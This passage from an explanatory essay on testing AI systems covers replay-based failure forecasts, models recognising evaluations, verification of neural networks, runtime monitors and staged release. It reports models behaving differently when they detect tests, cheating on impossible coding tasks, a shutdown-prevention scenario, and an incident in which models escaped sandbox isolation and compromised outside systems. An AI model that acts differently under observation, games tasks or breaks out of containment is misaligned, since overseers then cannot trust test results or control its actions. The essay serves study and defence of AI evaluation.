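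The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The rates would have agreed if the replay system had matched the real one, but they didn't, which showed that differences between the two systems caused most of the large errors. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since fixed the part of the replay system they suspect most.

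The comparison has some limits. The researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the results, but they had changed the method after GPT-5.4's release. They left out business customers and conversations with attached files, and they simulated only one reply at a time. Replaying a million conversations also gives only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, old conversations won't include requests for it.

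Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common.

### When a model recognises the test

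Replay also produces tests that look like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues measured in three ways how often GPT-5.2 recognised a test. They gave the complete record of a conversation to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it was a test. They also searched the model's own reasoning for statements that someone was testing its behaviour, and for any reasoning about how others would grade or oversee it:

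| Measure | Real use | Replay | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of its behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The first row shows what the model can recognise when asked, and the other two show what came up without prompting. The difference is large. The fresh copy also recognised almost every run of ordinary coding and mathematics tests, though the model's reasoning in those runs never mentioned a test of its behaviour. The fresh copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as questions that read like an exam. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.2, and their rates may differ.

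Recognition makes a test misleading if the model then behaves differently. Suppose an agent deletes records without permission in 2% of the tasks it treats as real, but in only 0.1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, its failure rate in testing is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

In real use, the agent mistakes 5% of tasks for tests, so its failure rate is 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2%, or about 1.9%. This is more than six times the rate measured in testing, and running more of the same tests will only measure that lower rate more precisely.

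The general formula for the error is

(share of tests recognised − share of real tasks mistaken for tests) × (failure rate when the task seems real − failure rate when it seems a test)

Here that is 0.85 × 1.9, or about 1.6 percentage points. A single cue in the prompt can move the system from one kind of behaviour to another, as the sun reaching 12.3° does in the braking car example. The car's testers missed a narrow failure region by chance, whereas the cue that makes a task recognisable as a test also keeps most tests out of the region where the agent fails.

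### Making tests harder to recognise

Testers can reduce the first part of the formula by removing the cues. Some cues come from the environment, such as a simulated user who doesn't talk like a real one or tools that contradict each other. Others come from the task. A story in which a model discovers its manager's secret a few minutes before the manager shuts it down will look suspicious however well the testers simulate the email system.

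Petri 2.0 mainly changes the environment. A separate model checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that seem implausible for revision. The developers also rewrote many seed instructions. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47.3%. If the record-deleting agent's recognition rate fell by the same proportion, from 90% to about 47%, its failure rate in testing would rise from 0.29% to about 1.1%, still well below the real rate of 1.9%.

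Making the scenarios more realistic also led several models to take fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. After reading the conversations, Anthropic's researchers thought this was probably because some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave, which was now hidden among routine material. Testers therefore have to check that a model noticed the opportunity before they credit it with turning it down.

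Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real standing instructions, tool descriptions and code to work with. A judge model then compared each audit with a real coding session and chose the one that seemed real. It chose the audit 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6% without the real materials. The model under test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on impossible programming tasks about as often as before. This may mean that recognising the test had little effect on its cheating, or that the audits were still too easy to recognise, since 32.8% is well below the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the two apart.

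Real materials alone didn't help in a more dramatic scenario, in which a model could prevent its own shutdown, and the judge almost never took those audits for real sessions. Rewriting the story raised the share of audits it took for real sessions to 15.0%, and adding the real materials as well raised it to 19.3%.

The judge also flagged genuine conversations as possible tests when users had made harmful requests. A model that treats alarming situations as tests may make the same mistake in a real emergency. This is harmless if the model behaves better in tests, but could be dangerous if it treats tests as games.

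Dish, an add-on for Petri, runs the target inside the actual software that coding agents use. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that the target gets the same standing instructions and tools as in real use, while the auditor writes to it as a user would. Meridian Labs built Dish with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

The institute also tested three Claude models in a realistic simulation of AI research and found no sabotage. The models couldn't reliably tell real tasks run through the simulation from the original records, but they could still recognise the safety scenarios to some extent. As with the shutdown audits, the remaining clues seem to be in the task itself. Testers can't remove all of them, because a test for sabotage has to give the model a reason and an opportunity to commit it.

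### Does recognition change behaviour?

Recognising a test causes no error if the model would have done the same thing anyway, because the second part of the formula is then zero. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff that supports this objection. They wrote parts of the models' reasoning themselves, adding or removing remarks about being tested, and found that these remarks had little effect on behaviour in the openly available reasoning models they studied.

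Results differ for other models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in a safety test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), another group made models more or less aware of a test by changing their internal signals, and the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

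Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* offers an explanation for why the direction of the effect varies. The researchers put Gemini in three kinds of artificial situation. In one, it had to guess a number and could cheat by opening the file containing the answer. In runs where its reasoning clearly treated the situation as contrived, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often as it did across all runs. But it behaved better than average when it described the situation as a trap or a safety test, and worse when it described it as a puzzle or a role-play.

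The researchers point out that this is a correlation, so Gemini's interpretation may not have caused its behaviour. If it did, testers can't assume that a test gives a lower limit on how often a model will misbehave, because a model that cheats when it interprets a task as a puzzle may cheat more often in testing than in real use. It could still cheat in real use, since real work can also look like a puzzle.

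A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a study in which researchers trained models on documents describing how safety tests work. The models then scored better on such tests, although their reasoning never mentioned being tested. Asking a model afterwards whether it was in a test doesn't show whether it recognised the test at the time, because it may work this out only when asked. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of recognition in open models and found that only 1 of 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant. A developer who reports a low recognition rate therefore needs to say how they measured it.

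A high recognition rate doesn't by itself invalidate a test. But the effect of recognition on behaviour depends on the model and the task, so testers have to measure that effect as well as the rate. They can do this, for example, by running the same task with and without an obvious cue that it is a test, and they have to repeat the measurement for each new model.

### Keeping the test separate from the world

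Unlike a simulated car, which can't drive out of its simulator, an agent in a sandbox runs on real computers, often with a real network nearby. The barriers people build to separate the test from the outside world can fail.

In July 2026, the isolation around OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model it had never released. The models were running with reduced safeguards, so the safety of everyone outside the tests depended more heavily on the isolation.

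OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, had been helping to check its findings since early in its response. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also worked with OpenAI to assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report describes several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments, which OpenAI missed or didn't act on.

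Those signs were equivalent to a small margin. If testers record only whether an agent reached the outside world, they pass a run in which it tried and failed, the same as one in which it never tried. Counting the attempts gives a warning before one succeeds, as long as the agent can't change the records and someone has the authority to stop the tests.

A sandbox that contained last year's model may fail to contain a new one that is better at finding weaknesses. Testers need to check the isolation again for each model, ideally by first having people who didn't build the sandbox try to break it.

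Making tests more realistic can make it harder to keep the agent from affecting real systems. Williams and colleagues note that letting an unreleased model act on live systems would defeat the purpose of testing it, because it could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. As a compromise, they use read-only connections, which give the agent realistic replies but should prevent it from changing anything. Each connection still needs checking, because an error in its settings could turn a simulated action into a real one.

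## What can supply the missing guarantee between test points

A more realistic test environment makes each result more trustworthy, but it leaves gaps between the tests. To draw any conclusion about the system's behaviour in those gaps, developers need a limit on that behaviour that doesn't come from test results. They can prove one for a finished network or build one in when they design the system. Otherwise, they can reduce the harm from an unexpected failure by adding a simple backup or releasing the system to a few users first.

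### Proving what a network will do

A trained network is a long calculation, and anyone who has the file can work out what it does to a whole range of inputs at once. Take a tiny network that scores how likely an object is to be a pedestrian. Its only input, x, is the amount of glare in the picture, from 0 to 1. It has two *neurons*, units that each compute a value and replace it with zero if it is negative, an operation known as ReLU:

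h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

score = 0.6 + 0.4h₁ − 0.4h₂

The car brakes if the score is above 0.5. To prove that it always brakes, a program computes bounds on each neuron's output, then on the score. Since x lies between 0 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. The lowest score these bounds allow is 0.6 + 0 − 0.2, or 0.4, which is below 0.5, so the proof fails. But the score can't fall to 0.4, because x would have to be 0 in one neuron and 1 in the other.

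The program can split the range in half and try again. For x between 0 and 0.5, h₂ is zero and the score is at least 0.6. For x between 0.5 and 1, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so the score is again at least 0.6. The car therefore brakes at every level of glare, including untested levels.

More elaborate methods record how the neurons' values depend on each other, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computing. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, says that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" by overestimating the possible range, but that they work well in practice. Overestimating the range may prevent a method from proving something true, but it shouldn't cause it to prove something false.

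An exact method has to consider whether each neuron passes its value on or outputs zero. With 300 neurons there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) reports that this exponential growth limited earlier exact methods. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a way to postpone most of the work. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the program lets a neuron's input and output be inconsistent temporarily, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to.

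The standard example is ACAS Xu, a relative of the collision-avoidance system that Lee and colleagues searched for failures. Its prototype uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which choose a turn from five numbers describing the aircraft. Researchers might try to prove, for example, that a network never advises flying straight on when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. They check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The first attempts took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs have now completed all 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

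The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, also tackled much larger networks:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The image classifier's 138 million parameters make its verification look more impressive than it is. Each property covers only the immediate surroundings of one picture, and some allow only a single pixel to change, whereas each ACAS Xu property covers a sizeable part of the range of five inputs. Gaps remain between the small regions around the test pictures, and there are far too many possible pictures to fill them.

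Developers can train a network to be easier to prove things about, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that sorts small pictures into ten types. It classified 83.5% of pictures correctly, and for 66.0% its answer was provably correct even if every number in the picture changed by up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. For a version trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across these and four similar networks, the verification program α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within the limit of 1,000 seconds each.

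The provers are also software, with bugs of their own. On the competition's main benchmarks, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a failure without a valid counterexample. Rounding adds to the difficulty, since many proofs assume exact arithmetic and the network's computer doesn't use it. The organisers would eventually like every program to output a proof that other software can check. That seems the right remedy, especially as an AI coding tool, Claude Code, wrote much of the program that came second. (It made no recorded errors.)

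### Building in a limit on change

Developers can also design a network to have a low Lipschitz constant. If training keeps every layer from enlarging differences between its inputs, the constant for the whole network is at most 1, however many layers it has. A pedestrian score of 0.8 then can't fall to the braking threshold of 0.5 unless the input changes by at least 0.3.

The car's decision still flips at 0.5, so its margin can still jump, but testers can use the limit to work out how far a given picture is from the flip. A strict limit also makes the network less capable, because it rules out sharp distinctions that the task needs, such as between amber and red lights. If developers instead calculate a limit for an ordinary network, the result tends to be very loose, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

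*Randomised smoothing* can limit how quickly any classifier's output changes between similar pictures, without looking inside the classifier. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes a vote among the classifier's answers. The vote can change only gradually because similar pictures produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the share of votes for the top label and p_B the share for the runner-up. The label is then certain to stay the same for any change to the picture smaller than

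R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two converted shares are 2.33 and −2.33, and R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

This is the same argument as for nearby tests, but with a proven L. Cohen and colleagues note that the converted vote share can change by at most 1/σ, here 4, per unit of distance. The converted share starts at 2.33 and must fall to zero before another label can win, so the picture must change by a distance of at least 2.33 / 4, or about 0.58.

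Distance here means straight-line distance, with each of the picture's numbers running from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.58 allows a single number to change by 148 brightness steps out of 255. If all 150,528 numbers change equally, each can change by less than half a step, so the radius doesn't even cover invisible one-step changes across the whole picture, which can fool a network.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. These are the results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

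| Noise (σ) | Accuracy | Radius | Correct and certified to that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The vote shares are estimates, so each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one picture took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Without a certificate, the program could answer in 0.15 seconds using 100 copies, but it gave no answer 12% of the time. Adding that 0.15 seconds to the braking car's reaction time would use up 2.25 m of the 7.5 m margin. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions that certify larger radii or regions of other shapes, and a series of negative results.

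### Pixels, scenes and whole journeys

Real scenes change by more than half a brightness step per pixel. If the lens flare brightens 1,000 of the picture's numbers by 100 steps each, the picture moves by √1,000 × 100 / 255, or 12.4, which is more than twenty times the certified radius. A certificate for the picture without flare therefore doesn't cover the picture with flare.

Pixel certificates are still useful against sensor noise, or against an attacker who makes changes too small to see. For other purposes, researchers have started to describe the region in terms of the scene. One benchmark in the competition joins two networks. The first draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four more numbers controlling the surroundings, and the second estimates the distance from the drawing. The prover has to show that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance as all five numbers vary within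 small ranges. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of 21 cases and disproved 12. But a proof covers only what the first network can draw, so it leaves out lens flare if that network never learned to draw it. The developers therefore have to validate the drawings as they would a simulator.

In another benchmark, a camera moves around a room. The provers settled 99 of 100 cases, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025° in either direction. Covering half a degree of rotation with ranges that small would take 1,000 proofs.

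A second objection is that these proofs concern one component. Showing that the tracker labels a picture correctly doesn't show that the car will stop. But such a proof can help establish a premise that a test relies on. One test of the braking car covered every speed up to 15 m/s, provided that the software always reacted in 0.5 s. If somebody proved that the tracker never loses a pedestrian in the relevant pictures, and timed the rest of the software to confirm that it reacts within 0.5 s, the physics of braking would guarantee the result for that whole range of speeds.

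Some researchers prove properties of the whole closed loop, meaning the controller together with the system it controls. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the task is to prove that a network steers a drone back to a stable state from anywhere in a given region. Two programs settled all 80 cases, proving the property in 68. The network had only 275 parameters, and a second small network modelled the drone's motion. A learned driving system has many millions of parameters and takes its input from cameras, so closed-loop proofs are still far from covering the systems that most need them.

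### Depending less on the learned part

It may be easier to make the gaps between test points harmless than to find out what happens in them. The simplest way is to narrow the operating domain. If the maker limits the braking car to 13 m/s, it needs 25.6 m to stop even when the flare delays its reaction to 1.1 s, so it stops 4.4 m short of a pedestrian 30 m ahead. The maker doesn't need to know about the flare, because a lower speed increases the margin everywhere. It could instead ban driving in low sun, but only if it suspected that low sun was a problem. Either restriction makes the car less useful, since it must drive more slowly or stay parked on winter mornings.

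Engineers can also add a *runtime monitor*, which watches the system in use and hands control to a simple *fallback* when the system gets close to a limit. The Department of Defense calls this "runtime assurance" and lists it among its recommended practices for autonomous systems. Suppose the braking car has a radar that measures the distance to whatever is ahead. The radar triggers the brakes, with a 0.1 s delay, if that distance falls below the braking distance plus 0.1 s of travel plus 2 m. At 15 m/s the trigger distance is 15 + 1.5 + 2, or 18.5 m.

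In an ordinary stop, the tracker brakes first and the radar never intervenes. When the flare hides the pedestrian, the car reaches the trigger distance after 0.77 s, the radar brakes, and the car stops 2 m short. The margin still drops abruptly at 12.3°, but only from 7.5 m to 2 m. The guarantee now depends on a two-input formula, which engineers can check thoroughly, and on the radar and brakes working as specified, but not on the tracker.

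The fallback may brake hard for a drifting plastic bag, and the van behind may not stop in time. If the engineers make it less sensitive to avoid this, it will miss some pedestrians. It also can't help anyone who steps out less than 16.5 m ahead. Some systems, such as aircraft in flight, have no safe fallback because they can't simply stop.

A monitor can also fail abruptly. Its output jumps at a threshold by design, but engineers know where the threshold is and can test both sides of it. The danger is greater if the monitor is itself a neural network, such as one trained to recognise unfamiliar pictures, because it may fail in a narrow range of conditions that nobody has found. The monitor and the tracker may also fail from the same cause. If the tracker fails at 0.44% of sun heights and an unrelated fault makes the monitor miss 1% of pedestrians, both fail together 0.0044% of the time.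 If the monitor uses the same camera and the same flare blinds it, they fail together 0.44% of the time, and the monitor adds no protection. The best reply to the objection is therefore to keep the monitor simple and give it a different sensor, rather than add a second learned system.

### Releasing in stages

Users will eventually find the failures that these methods miss. In a *staged release*, the developer gives the system to a small group, watches for failures, and gives it to more people only if it has performed well.

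A staged release guarantees very little about the system. Suppose a first group makes 100,000 trips without a failure. By the 3/N rule, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000. If the next stage is a million trips, a rate just under that limit would still produce about 30 failures on average. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance that the next million trips will be free of failures, based on this record alone, is 1/11, or about 9%.

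Staging limits how many people are exposed when a failure first appears, but only if the developer notices the failure, can stop or withdraw the system quickly, and starts with users who resemble the later ones. A fleet released in June could reach full size before winter, when it might first meet a pedestrian with the sun at 12.5° during the morning rush. An attacker who has found a weakness can also wait to exploit it until the system is fully released. No stage is small enough if a single failure would be catastrophic, so staging suits harms that are limited and reversible.

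### How much of this reaches language models

For large language models in 2026, proofs over whole regions of input are mostly infeasible. One reason, given in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), is that a method that treats the model as a black box would have to try every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words), there are about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens. The paper argues that proofs are practical only for sets of texts that follow a formal pattern, such as dates in a fixed format. It also argues that limiting the Lipschitz constant suits language models poorly, because the limit applies to distances between the numbers that represent words, not to the words themselves, and because it blunts the sharp shifts of attention that such models rely on. Certificates from randomised smoothing also apply to those numbers rather than to the words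 if the noise is added to the numbers.

The networks that provers can handle are far smaller. *Transformers*, the type of network behind language models, appear in some of the competition's vehicle-drawing networks, but only five input numbers vary there. The transformer benchmark uses picture classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. One program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties of these classifiers, compared with 123 for the winner. A false proof could easily go undetected on this benchmark, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed it, had removed most cases with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere.

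The competition does include a text benchmark, which tests whether a classifier recognises medical questions and questions such as "are you a robot?". A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the provers examine only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters and takes those numbers as input. For each sentence, they check the smallest box that contains its rephrasings. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box in 418 of 1,080 cases and found a counterexample in the other 662. But a counterexample is a point in the box, and may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

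*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) targets larger models, the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. It extends findings about a model's inner workings from a single input to a region around it. In one comparison, two parts of BERT-tiny couldn't be distinguished using regions that extended equally in every direction, but could be using regions shaped by paraphrases of real sentences. This is a promising way to address the lack of a natural distance between texts. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, and knowing which words part of a model attends to doesn't guarantee what an agent will do.

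Limits outside the model work much better. If an agent handles returns for the shop in the earlier example, a few lines of code in the refund tool can block any payment larger than the price on the order. That rule holds in every conversation, including untested ones, and still holds when the shop switches to a new model. Similarly, read-only access prevents an agent from deleting records however someone words the request, as long as the access controls work.

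Such rules cover only what a programmer can state exactly. Code can check the size of a refund, but not whether the agent misled the customer about her rights. Developers often use a second language model to judge that. This may be useful, but the second model is a learned monitor and is itself sensitive to wording. For harms like this, developers still depend on sampled tests and on what they learn from a gradual release.
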